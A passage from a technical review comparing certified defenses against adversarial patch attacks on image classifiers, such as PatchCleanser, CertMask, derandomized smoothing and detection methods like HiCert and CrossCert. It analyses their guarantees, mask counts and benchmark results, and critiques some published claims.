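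An image that fails the condition may still be safe. Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks except masks 2 and 3 together. If some other mask hides the patch, the proof still works, because it only uses pairs that include that mask. An attack could succeed only with a patch that no mask besides 2 or 3 hides.

If only mask 2 hides the patch, the correct label under mask 2 fails the test in step 2, because adding mask 3 changes it. To exploit this, the attacker still has to make a wrong label the most common one in step 1, and there may be no choice of pixels that does so. The defender still does not certify the image, because two-mask correctness does not depend on what a patch can achieve.

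In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 63.6%. It correctly labelled 69.9% under an attack that tried ten patch positions per image with 200 optimisation steps, so at most 6.3% of the images were safe but failed the condition. The true figure is probably lower, because Xiang and colleagues optimised the patches against the undefended classifier, and an attack designed for double masking would presumably succeed more often.

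### CertMask: more coverage in place of a second round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, drop the second round and use more masks in the first. PatchCleanser requires at least one mask to hide the patch, whereas CertMask requires at least c masks to hide it at every possible position. In the main experiments, c is 6. The defense labels the image under each mask once and then follows this rule:

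- If all the labels agree, return that label.
- If they disagree and one label appears exactly c times, return that label.
- Otherwise, return the most common label.

The exact count seems to come from assuming that the classifier predicts the correct label under all c masks that hide the patch, and that the attacker changes the label under every other mask.

To work out how many masks they need, Lyu and colleagues track the centre of the patch. A mask of width M hides a patch of width p whenever the patch's centre lies in a central square of width M − p. Covering an image of width L once therefore takes ⌈L / (M − p)⌉ masks per side. For sixfold coverage, they place the masks three times as densely in one direction and twice as densely in the other, which takes

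⌈3L / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (M − p)⌉ masks.

For 32×32 patches on ImageNet, the masks are 48 pixels wide. Single coverage then takes 14 × 14 = 196 masks, and sixfold coverage takes 42 × 28 = 1,176.

Lyu and colleagues present their count for single coverage as a lower bound, but PatchCleanser's formulas give single coverage with only 144 masks of the same width, as the previous table shows. The counts differ for two reasons. Lyu and colleagues let the patch's centre lie anywhere in the image, even where part of the patch would fall outside it. They also measure positions as continuous distances, which gives each mask a range of 16 pixels, although it can hide a patch at 17 starting positions.

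CertMask makes 1,176 predictions per image, which exceeds even PatchCleanser's worst case of 666, and challenger masking never needs more than 71. The CertMask paper describes its method as much more efficient than PatchCleanser because the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, not its square. This comparison is misleading because CertMask needs far more masks.

The reported gains in certified accuracy are large. These are the figures for the vision transformer:

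| Dataset and patch | PatchCleanser | CertMask |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 89.1% | 96.4% |

Both defenses have nearly the same clean accuracy. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gains partly to a fixed layout of masks, which they contrast with "randomized masking" in PatchCleanser. But PatchCleanser also fixes its mask positions in advance, using formulas.

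### What CertMask's proof leaves out

The four theorems by Lyu and colleagues cover only the geometry: when a mask hides a patch, how many masks are needed, and how close one of the layouts comes to the minimum number. None shows that the rule returns the correct label, although Lyu and colleagues say in the abstract of the version published in March 2026 that they prove the coverage condition sufficient for certification.

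CertMask can return the wrong label even if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every single mask. In the subtle attack on the bus, each patch position has one mask that hides it, so c = 1. The labels are "bus", "bus", "bus" and "boat". "Boat" appears exactly once, so CertMask returns it. PatchCleanser rejects "boat" because adding mask 1 changes the label.

More coverage does not solve the problem. With c = 6 and 1,176 masks, an attacker who changes exactly six labels to "boat" and leaves the other 1,170 as "bus" wins in the same way. Such a patch may be hard to find, but a certificate has to rule it out.

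A more ordinary attack can also succeed. Neighbouring masks in this layout are only about five to eight pixels apart, so many of them hide nearly all of the patch and may well restore the correct label, "bus". "Bus" might then appear 20 times and the wrong label, "tram", 1,156 times. No label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns the most common one, "tram".

A cleverer counting rule wouldn't help either. Suppose two patch positions are so far apart that no mask hides both. The masks that hide the left position all give "cat", those that hide the right position all give "dog", and the others give any mixture of labels. These labels could come from a picture of a cat with a patch on the left or a picture of a dog with a patch on the right, even if the classifier would label the clean image correctly under each mask. A rule that uses only these labels must give the same answer in both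 cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Double masking can tell the two cases apart because it also uses the labels from pairs of masks.

Only the first part of CertMask's rule is proven. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every single mask, and all the labels on the attacked image agree, then that shared label must be correct, since some of the masks hide the patch. If the labels disagree, the defender can tell that something is wrong with the image, but not which label to trust. This supports a detection certificate, whereas PatchCleanser provides a recovery certificate.

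CertMask's results suggest that its certified accuracy measures something close to this weaker condition, though Lyu and colleagues do not describe the check behind their figures. On ImageNet with 3% patches, certified accuracy was highest with single coverage, at 78.6%, and fell to 74.0% with sixfold coverage. A check of single masks would produce this pattern, because each additional mask is another chance for the classifier to make a mistake. Using the same single-coverage masks six times over also gave 78.6%, as expected, because identical masked images get identical labels.

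Clean accuracy moved in the opposite direction, rising from 82.0% with single coverage to 84.5% with sixfold coverage. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to higher coverage needing fewer masks, but their own formula gives more masks. A more likely reason is that with c = 1, one stray label is enough to override all the others, even on a clean image.

The fairest comparison for CertMask's 75.5% on ImageNet is therefore another detection result. Xiang and colleagues tested Minority Reports, an earlier masking defense that only detects attacks, with the same vision transformer and PatchCleanser's masks. Minority Reports reached up to 74.3% against patches of the same size, so most of CertMask's apparent gain over PatchCleanser probably comes from certifying detection instead of recovery.

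## How far does each certificate depend on the model's architecture and training?

PatchCleanser's proof works for any classifier that always gives the same label to the same image. The number of images it certifies still depends on the classifier, which has to label each image correctly under every pair of masks. The other defenses also differ in which networks their proofs allow and which networks often pass the certification check.

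| Approach | Networks the proof allows | What the network must do well |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | Any network whose layers have rules for computing bounds | Keep its bounds tight, which so far takes a small network and special training |
| Robust masking, BagCert | Networks whose local features have small receptive fields | Find evidence for the right class in many small regions |
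| Derandomized smoothing | Any | Recognise an object from one strip or block |
| PatchCleanser | Any | Recognise an object with two squares missing |

### Larger and smaller receptive fields

Robust masking and BagCert depend most directly on architecture, because both need a patch to leave most local features untouched. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues tested how small the receptive fields should be by running robust masking with three versions of BagNet on ImageNette, using a patch that covered 2% of the image. The second column follows from their window formula, with a stride of 8 pixels for all three networks.

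| Network | Window a patch can corrupt | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 8×8 features | 96.3% | 86.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 6×6 features | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| BagNet-9 | 5×5 features | 91.8% | 82.8% |

Clean accuracy rises with the size of the receptive field, but certified accuracy is highest at the intermediate size, BagNet-17. BagNet-33 classifies more images correctly than BagNet-17, but more of those images fail certification. BagNet-9's regions contain too little of the object for accurate classification.

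The two larger networks, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, have nearly the same certified accuracy. BagNet-17 is ahead by 0.1 percentage points for 1% patches and by 0.9 points for 3% patches. BagNet-33 has 1.3 to 1.5 points higher clean accuracy, so a defender who expects few attacks might well prefer it.

All three networks lose accuracy because of their small receptive fields, even before any defense is added. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of images correctly, while an undefended BagNet-17 classifies only 56.5% correctly. Robust masking against 2% patches lowers BagNet-17's accuracy to 54.6%. The architecture therefore accounts for almost 20 of the 21.5 points between PatchGuard and an ordinary ResNet-50, and the masking rule accounts for about 2.

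### How much of the image one prediction uses

The share of the image that the network sees in a single prediction explains much of the difference in accuracy between the defenses.

| ImageNet defense | What one prediction uses | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | A 17×17 region of a 224×224 image | 0.6% |
| Derandomized smoothing | A column 25 pixels wide in an image 299 pixels wide | 8.4% |
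| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | A 224×224 image without two 64×64 squares | At least 83.7% |

The columns in derandomized smoothing together cover the whole image, but the base classifier never receives two distant columns at once. One column may contain a dog's ear and another its tail, and the classifier has to predict the breed from each separately. Adding up the votes cannot replace information about how the parts fit together. PatchCleanser's classifier usually still receives the whole dog except for one or two masked regions.

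PatchCleanser therefore keeps nearly all of the original model's accuracy on clean images. Xiang and colleagues report that the best earlier certified defenses reached about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet, while PatchCleanser reached 83.9% with a classifier that scores 84.8% undefended. They attribute the earlier defenses' low accuracy to small receptive fields, and list derandomized smoothing among the defenses that are "fundamentally incompatible" with state-of-the-art classifiers.

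That claim is wrong for derandomized smoothing, which restricts the network's input rather than its architecture. Each prediction uses only a strip of the image, but the proof allows any network to label the strip. Levine and Feizi had used ResNets, and in the same year as the PatchCleanser paper, Salman and colleagues showed how much a different network could improve the result.

### Vision transformers in derandomized smoothing

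A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square tiles and turns each tile into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the tile's content and position. Self-attention layers can then update each token with information from every other token. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and connects distant parts of the image only after many layers.

Salman and colleagues expected transformers to handle ablated views better than convolutional networks because self-attention can, from the first layer on, concentrate on the few visible tiles, while a convolutional network has to process large blank areas. To test this, they kept the column width and voting rule fixed and changed only the base classifier, comparing transformers with ResNets of similar size. The columns were 19 pixels wide, or 8.5% of the width of a 224×224 image, and the patch covered 2% of the image.

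| Base classifier | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% |

Without a defense, the transformers were already 3 to 4 points more accurate. With the defense, the gap in clean accuracy grew to 12 points for the smaller pair and 8 for the larger one. Most of the transformers' advantage therefore seems to come from being especially good at classifying ablated views. ViT-S was also up to 12 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-50 when each labeled single columns.

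This strength does not make an ordinary transformer robust. Salman and colleagues easily broke undefended transformers and ResNets with simple patch attacks. The same network would also be useless in PatchGuard if it received the whole image, since self-attention lets a patch influence every token in the first layer. In derandomized smoothing, most views blank out the patch, so global attention does not weaken the certificate.

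The gain on CIFAR-10 was smaller. With columns 4 pixels wide, certified accuracy rose from 59.0% for ResNet-50 to 63.8% for ViT-S, and from 62.0% for the wide ResNet to 67.6% for ViT-B. Salman and colleagues label these results as being for 4×4 patches but list them beside earlier defenses' results for 5×5 patches. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the networks, but it may make the comparison with earlier defenses invalid.

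Training also affected certified accuracy. Levine and Feizi had reported 14.0% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues reached 18.3% with the same type of network and columns that covered almost the same share of the image. They found that ResNets could do significantly better than Levine and Feizi had reported if the best checkpoint from training was used instead of the last one.

#### Leaving out the blank tiles

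Transformers can also skip the blank parts of an ablated image, which ordinary convolutional networks cannot do. Salman and colleagues give each tile its position code, then drop the tokens for completely blank tiles and run the self-attention layers on the rest. The remaining tokens keep their position codes, so the network can still use each tile's location. Accuracy on the ablated views barely changes.

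With the usual tiles of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image has 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. A column 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of tiles, so the network processes only 28 or 42 tokens. This made the smoothed transformers about 6 to 22 times as fast as smoothed ResNets of similar size. Skipping the other tokens does not affect the certificate, because each view's label still depends only on that view.

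#### Wider columns

The better base classifier also allowed wider columns with little loss of certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues tested the ViT-B they had trained on 19-pixel columns with 37-pixel columns. Clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2%, and certified accuracy stayed almost the same, at 38.2%. A 32×32 patch touches 68 of the 224 columns at the larger width, up from 50, so the winning label needs a larger lead, but the more accurate votes apparently made up for this. They found no steep trade-off for ResNets on ImageNet either, although there is one on CIFAR-10.

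The defended transformer's accuracy of 73.2% is within 3 points of an undefended ResNet-50's. Much of the accuracy that derandomized smoothing had lost was therefore due to the network rather than the method. The narrow view still lowers ViT-B's clean accuracy by 8.6 points, whereas PatchCleanser lowers its ViT's by 0.9 points. PatchCleanser also certifies far more images, although its ViT started from a slightly higher undefended accuracy.

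#### ECViT and ViP

*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (2022) introduced ECViT, a later defense that changes both the transformer's training and its structure. ECViT first trains the network on ablated images in several stages, so that it picks up more local detail without losing the meaning of the whole image. It then replaces attention across the whole image with attention inside separate bands and fine-tunes the modified network. With 19-pixel columns on ImageNet, the ViT-B version reached 73.5% clean accuracy and certified 40.7% of images against patches covering 2% of the image, about 4 and 2 points higher, respectively, than Salman and colleagues' ViT-B.

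Li, Zhang and Xie's *ViP* (2022) starts from a masked autoencoder, a transformer that has learned to reconstruct images from a small share of their tiles. This pretraining closely resembles a base classifier's task on ablated views. ViP uses the same kind of transformer for both recovery and detection certificates.

*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) lists derandomized smoothing and pixel masking as the two main categories of defense that aim to work with any architecture.

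### PatchCleanser with three kinds of network

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a ResNet, a ViT and ResMLP, a network that mixes information between tiles through fully connected layers instead of attention or convolution. These are the results on ImageNet with a 2% patch:

| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 82.3% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
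| ViT | 84.8% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ResMLP | 80.2% | 79.4% | 53.8% |

With each of the three networks, the defense certifies at least twice the 26.0% of images that PatchGuard certifies, and it lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. The networks differ much more in certified accuracy than in clean accuracy. The ViT leads the ResNet by 2.3 points on clean images and by 9.1 points in certification, so masking also disrupts its predictions less. ResMLP certifies slightly more images than the ResNet even though it classifies fewer clean images correctly.

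Xiang and colleagues, citing other research, attribute the ViT's lead to how well transformers tolerate missing pixels. But their ViT has roughly three times as many parameters as either of the other networks, so its size may have contributed. Salman and colleagues' comparison is more convincing on this point because they matched the networks for size.

All these results come from networks trained with Cutout, a step that Xiang and colleagues describe as optional. During fine-tuning, it blanks out two squares of 128×128 pixels at random places in each 224×224 training image. The proof holds without Cutout, but certified accuracy is often lower. Each cell in the next table gives certified accuracy without Cutout, then with it.

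| Dataset and patch | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 2% | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |
| ImageNette, 2% | 88.1% → 94.4% | 94.2% → 96.4% | 91.3% → 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| SVHN, 2.4% | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

On ImageNet, the choice of network matters more than the training, since a ViT without Cutout certifies more images than a ResNet with it. On SVHN, a dataset of small photographs of house numbers, a ResNet with Cutout does better, certifying 65.3% of the images compared with 18.4% for a ViT without it.

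The SVHN results also show that high clean accuracy doesn't imply high certified accuracy. Without Cutout, the defended ResNet classifies 96.6% of clean SVHN images correctly but certifies only 0.9%. With Cutout, its clean accuracy is almost the same, at 96.9%. Each SVHN image is centred on one digit, so a few central masks can probably hide what distinguishes a 3 from an 8, and a single wrong prediction on a masked image loses the certificate.

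### Training on the worst masks

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues noticed that networks trained with Cutout, which masks random squares, still misclassified some masked images in which a person could easily recognise the object. Random squares rarely land where they harm classification most, so the team trains on the pairs of masks that cause the largest classification error.

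Finding the worst pair among 36 masks takes 666 predictions for each training image, which is too slow. Greedy Cutout instead searches in two rounds, using 36 + 35 = 71 predictions. It applies each mask alone, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then tries each of the others as a second mask. The pair it finds may not be the worst, but it is usually a hard one.

A faster version tries nine larger masks, finds the worst, and then tries only the four smaller masks that together cover the same area. Doing this for both the first and second masks takes 26 predictions. The network then trains on two copies of the image, one with the larger masks and one with the smaller ones.

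The next table compares certified accuracy after training with ordinary Cutout and with the faster version of Greedy Cutout. All results use PatchCleanser's 36 masks. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional network whose design uses ideas from transformers.

| Network | ImageNet, 2% | ImageNet, 3% | CIFAR-10, 2.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 54.3% → 58.9% | 50.9% → 56.6% | 77.8% → 84.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 58.3% → 61.8% | 55.0% → 59.4% | 82.8% → 87.3% |
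| ViT | 61.2% → 63.1% | 58.1% → 62.3% | 87.9% → 92.0% |

On SVHN, certified accuracy rose from 55.5% to 67.5% for the ResNet and from 67.5% to 76.8% for the ViT. However, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.3 to 1.2 points for 2% patches.

Better training also narrows the gap between architectures. For 2% patches on ImageNet, the ViT's lead over the ResNet shrank from 6.9 points to 4.2. For 1% patches, ConvNeXt overtook the ViT, by 66.5% to 65.6%. A convolutional network with a modern design and suitable training can therefore handle missing squares about as well as a transformer.

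Saha and colleagues also checked whether the gain comes from finding hard masks or from training with the same masks that the defense uses. They trained networks on random pairs from the defense's mask sets. With 36 masks, certified accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary Cutout. They then hid the area that Grad-CAM identified as most important to the prediction. For the ResNet with 3% patches on ImageNet, this certified 51.1% of images, compared with 50.3% for random pairs and 56.6% for Greedy Cutout.

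The most damaging place for a mask is evidently not always the most important part of the image. Saha and colleagues suspect that the masks' long straight edges add misleading patterns, whose effect depends on what lies next to them. A search that measures the loss directly accounts for this.

### Traffic signs

The dependence on training is especially clear for road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to GTSRB, a dataset of 43 classes of German traffic signs. It used a small convolutional network on 32×32 images and a pretrained ResNet-50 on 128×128 images, with 36 masks and patches that cover 2.4% of the image.

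After normal training, the undefended networks classified 97.9% and 99.2% of clean images correctly, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8%. Any two masks left at least 82% of each image visible, about as much as in the ImageNet experiments, but they often covered the only part that identified its class. In the small network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask near the border of the image and between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, since limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

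Saxena and colleagues then trained both networks on images covered with random pairs of the defense's masks. Half the time, they drew the first mask from the 16 in the interior of the grid, so many training images showed signs with a hidden centre. They left the defense and its certification procedure unchanged.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under a test attack, defended |
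|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

With normal training, PatchCleanser lowered accuracy on attacked images. The undefended networks labelled 76.1% and 76.6% of these images correctly, and adding the defense reduced both figures by 2 to 3 points because the networks misread the masked signs. However, the test is weak evidence of how the defense would perform against a determined attacker, because Saxena and colleagues placed each patch at one random position and optimised it against the undefended network, not against the defense.

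The new training method raised certified accuracy, but this does not show that it is better than PatchCleanser's own. The baseline that Saxena and colleagues call "original PatchCleanser" leaves out the Cutout training that the original uses by default. On SVHN, where a central symbol also determines the class, Cutout alone raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Saha and colleagues found that training with random pairs of the defense's own masks was no better than Cutout. Ordinary Cutout might therefore achieve much of the same gain on traffic signs. Favoring central masks could add something, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on this dataset.

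Saxena and colleagues also used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network only once. They do not report how many speed-limit signs the retrained networks certify, so it is unclear whether these networks can use fragments of digits to tell speed limits apart or improved mainly on signs with a distinctive shape or colour.

Derandomized smoothing would probably have trouble with these signs too. Salman and colleagues warn that its accuracy may drop when the decisive evidence lies in one small region, because many ablated views leave out that region.

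### What "any classifier" means

A defender can use PatchCleanser with any image classifier, without changing its architecture or retraining it, and the certificates will be valid. The same is true of derandomized smoothing, although a classifier that has never been trained on narrow strips of images is unlikely to label them well.

But the proof does not guarantee high certified accuracy. With PatchCleanser and normal training, certified accuracy was 0.9% for a ResNet on SVHN and 59.4% for a ViT on ImageNet, even though the ResNet was far more accurate on clean images. To predict how well a classifier will do, a defender has to test it on masked images from the intended task.

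Training cannot remove every certification failure. Suppose two images from different classes differ only inside the area that some pair of masks hides. With those masks in place, the images are identical, so the classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for at least one. PatchCleanser can therefore certify at most one of the two, whatever classifier it uses.

A similar limit applies to every recovery defense. Suppose images A and B have different labels and differ only inside two squares, each the size of the patch. An attacker can copy the first square from B into A, or the second square from A into B. Both attacks produce the same image, so no defense can return the right label in both cases. PatchCleanser reaches this limit sooner because its masks are larger than the patch. In the ImageNet experiments they are twice as wide, so a pair of masks hides four times the area of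 two patches.

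## Is the right prediction certified, or only the detection of an attack?

If two images from different classes differ only inside two patch-sized squares, no recovery defense can certify both, because an attacker can turn them into the same picture. A defense that can raise an alarm instead of labeling that picture avoids this problem.

Interval bound propagation, derandomized smoothing, Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard, BagCert and PatchCleanser return a label for every image and give recovery certificates. Minority Reports, PatchGuard++, ScaleCert, PatchCensor (earlier called PatchVeto) and the detection mode of ViP give detection certificates. An attacker can still cause a wrong label on an image with a detection certificate, but the attack will also trigger an alarm.

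### How Minority Reports detects a patch

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, cover part of the image with a grey square, classify the rest, and look for a pattern in the labels as the square moves. For a 5×5 patch on a 28×28 MNIST digit, the steps are:

1. Place a 7×7 square at each of its 22 × 22 positions and record the label each time. This gives a grid of 484 labels.
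2. Look at every 3×3 block of neighbouring labels in the grid. If all nine agree, the block votes for that label. Otherwise it abstains.
3. If all the votes go to one class, return that class. If two or more classes receive votes, raise an alarm.

The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it hides the patch completely at three neighbouring positions in each direction, or nine in total. The attacker cannot influence the labels the network predicts at those nine positions. If all nine are right, their block votes for the true class. The defense then raises an alarm if any other class also gets a vote, and otherwise returns the true class. The defense's name refers to these nine labels, which are usually a small minority of the grid during an attack.

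This count holds only for patches away from the border. If the square can't extend past the edge of the image, only one position hides a patch in the corner, so patches near the edge need extra positions or must be handled separately.

The 3×3 blocks reduce false alarms. On a clean image, the network may misread a digit when the square hides an important stroke, but it rarely makes the same mistake at nine neighbouring positions. The full version of the defense drops the lowest of the nine confidences for a class and counts a vote if the average of the rest reaches a threshold. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

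McCoyd and colleagues tested the defense only on small images. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the defense would take almost a month on ImageNet. Later detectors therefore use fewer, larger masks.

### Why detection needs one mask and recovery needs two

With a covering mask set, such as PatchCleanser's 36 masks, the defender can detect an attack by labeling the image without a mask and then with each mask, and raising an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image. A clean image receives a detection certificate if all its masked copies get the true label, a condition called one-mask agreement.

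On an attacked image, the model still predicts the true label when a mask hides the patch. If the patch has caused a wrong label on the unmasked image, the two predictions disagree and the defense reports an attack.

A recovery defense also has to decide which of the conflicting labels is right, which PatchCleanser does by applying a second mask. With 36 masks, a detection certificate requires the right label on 36 masked copies, and a recovery certificate requires it on 666. Those 666 include the 36, so with the same classifier and masks, detection certifies at least as many images as recovery.

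Recovery is harder to certify than detection, and not only because of masking. Suppose images A and B belong to different classes and differ only inside one patch-sized square. An attacker can turn A into an exact copy of B. A defense that certifies detection for A must give this copy A's label or raise an alarm, so it will do the same for the real, unpatched B. If A and B instead differ inside two separate squares, recovery cannot be certified for both, but detection has no such conflict. Similarly, valid messages in an error-correcting code must be about twice as far apart for a receiver to correct an error as to notice it.

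Detectors also differ in what they guarantee to detect. Minority Reports and PatchGuard++ certify that every wrong label raises an alarm. PatchCensor and ViP certify that every change from the model's label on the clean image raises an alarm. If the model already misclassifies a clean image of a road sign, this second kind of certificate does not guarantee an alarm when an attacker leaves the wrong label in place.

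The distinction does not affect certified accuracy, which counts only images that the model labels correctly. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, point out that PatchCensor and ViP must score the same if they use the same network and masks. On ImageNet with 2% patches, the published figures are 69.4% for PatchCensor and 74.6% for ViP, so the gap must come from differences in their networks and mask settings. The same paper lists ScaleCert at 55.4% but notes that its guarantee is not deterministic.

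### Forcing an alarm

A detection certificate doesn't stop an attacker from setting off the alarm on image after image, since almost any patch that changes the label will trigger it. Xiang and colleagues give this as their main objection to Minority Reports, arguing that constant alarms can make a system unusable when no person is available to take over, as in a fully driverless car. A sticker on a stop sign might not make such a car misread the sign, but the car would still have to decide what to do at the junction.

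At a staffed checkpoint, an alarm is much less of a problem. Zhou and colleagues describe an inspection system that might mistake a graffitied revolver for a tin-opener, or a wanted person with a sticker on their face for someone else. An alarm brings an inspector, so an attacker who wants to pass unnoticed gains nothing from triggering one. However, someone who wants to disrupt the checkpoint could overload the staff by triggering many alarms.

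Whether detection is enough therefore depends on the attacker's goal, whether a human is available, and how often harmless images raise an alarm, since staff must check those too.

### The price in false alarms

Xiang and colleagues compared Minority Reports with PatchCleanser on ImageNet, using the same vision transformer and masks for both. Minority Reports reached 74.3% certified accuracy against 2% patches, but only at lower clean accuracy. When both defenses had a clean accuracy of about 84%, both had a certified accuracy of around 60%, so certifying only detection brought no clear gain at that level.

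This happens because a detector can certify more images by raising alarms more readily. But it also raises more alarms on clean images, and the comparison presumably counts those as errors.

PatchGuard++ controls this trade-off with a confidence threshold τ. It raises an alarm only if a masked copy gets a different label with confidence above τ, and it can certify a clean image only if every masked copy gets the true label with confidence above τ. Raising τ therefore reduces both false alarms and the number of images it can certify.

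HiCert (Zhou et al., 2025) uses confidence in the opposite way. It raises an alarm if any masked copy gets a different label, or the same label with confidence below τ. This lets it certify images that fail one-mask agreement, as long as every wrong label on a masked copy has confidence below τ.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a "50 km/h" sign without a mask and under every mask except one, where it predicts "100 km/h" with a confidence of 0.6. An attacker places a patch where that mask will cover it and makes the classifier predict "100 km/h" on the unmasked image and under all the other masks. All the predictions now agree, so ordinary one-mask detection raises no alarm. The masked copy that hides the patch is unchanged, so its confidence is still 0.6. With the confidence threshold τ set to 0.8, HiCert raises an alarm because 0.6 is below it.

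More generally, the copy that hides the patch gets either the true label or a wrong label with low confidence. If the attack makes the final label wrong, a true label on that copy disagrees with it, and a low-confidence wrong label sets off an alarm even if it matches.

The next table compares the rules on ImageNet with 32×32 patches. All rows use the same network, which labels 82.5% of clean images correctly. The last column gives the share of those correctly labelled images that trigger an alarm.

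| Detection rule | Certified accuracy | Clean images with the right label and no alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 82.0% | 0.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 77.9% | 5.6% |
| One-mask agreement | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

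At the same threshold, PatchGuard++ and HiCert have the same two percentages in opposite columns because their conditions for issuing a certificate and for raising no alert are swapped. On a correctly labelled clean image, PatchGuard++ raises no alert and HiCert issues a certificate if no masked copy has a confident wrong label. HiCert raises no alert and PatchGuard++ issues a certificate if every masked copy has a confident right label.

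HiCert's certified accuracy of 82.0% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Certified accuracy for detection means little without the false alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm on every image would certify all of them. HiCert becomes such a detector at τ = 1, yet Zhou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 82.5% for every threshold because their measure ignores alarms.

The extra alarms make predictions on the remaining images more trustworthy. With τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the clean images that pass without an alarm are labeled correctly, compared with 91.3% for one-mask agreement. HiCert also certifies about two-thirds of the clean images that the network mislabels. These certified images always raise an alarm, because the certificate must cover an attacker who leaves the image unchanged.

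Zhou and colleagues also tested the detectors with real attacks. On ImageNet with 32×32 patches, the attacks removed the disagreement between labels on almost all images that failed one-mask agreement, so a failed detection certificate was a good sign of actual vulnerability there. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, the attacks succeeded on just over a quarter of such images.

### CrossCert: when the attacker cannot force an alarm

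An attacker can often trigger a detector's alarm even on an image that PatchCleanser would label correctly. CrossCert identifies images on which an attacker cannot do this. It runs two recovery defenses, PatchCleanser and a vote over ablated views, and returns PatchCleanser's label. If the two labels differ, it raises an alarm.

If both defenses have a recovery certificate for a clean image and give it the same label, both will give that label to every patched version. They therefore cannot disagree, and no allowed patch can change the label or cause an alarm. Zhou and colleagues call this an *unwavering* certificate.

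CrossCert has to change PatchCleanser slightly to make this work. After a subtle attack, the original algorithm may not return the right label until step 3, because it never tests the majority label. CrossCert's version tests the majority label's masks as well. The mask that hides the patch then passes, so an image with two-mask correctness never reaches step 3. CrossCert can therefore raise an alarm at step 3 too.

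For a detection certificate, CrossCert lists the patch positions and wrong labels with which an attacker might fool each of its two defenses. If no wrong label appears in both lists for the same position, the defenses can't both predict the same wrong label, and any wrong label raises an alarm. This analysis certifies 63.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.1% for a simpler version that requires at least one defense to certify the image.

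| CrossCert with a vision transformer | ImageNet, 2% | CIFAR-10, 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81.8% | 98.7% |
| Right label or an alarm (detection) | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Right label, possibly with an alarm (recovery) | 57.8% | 88.7% |
| Right label and no alarm (unwavering) | 39.5% | 67.7% |

PatchCleanser on its own never raises an alarm, so every image it certifies would already qualify for an unwavering certificate. Adding the second defense lets CrossCert certify detection, but not recovery, for another 5.3% of ImageNet images. It also leaves 18.3% of images with a recovery certificate but not an unwavering one. For these images, an attacker can't change the predicted label but may be able to cause an alarm.

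The voting defense is CrossCert's main bottleneck, since it certified only 41.2% of ImageNet images by itself in a later test. CrossCert also does worse as a pure detector on ImageNet than PatchCensor and ViP, which certified 66.2% and 74.0% in the same experiments.

### Certificates without a label

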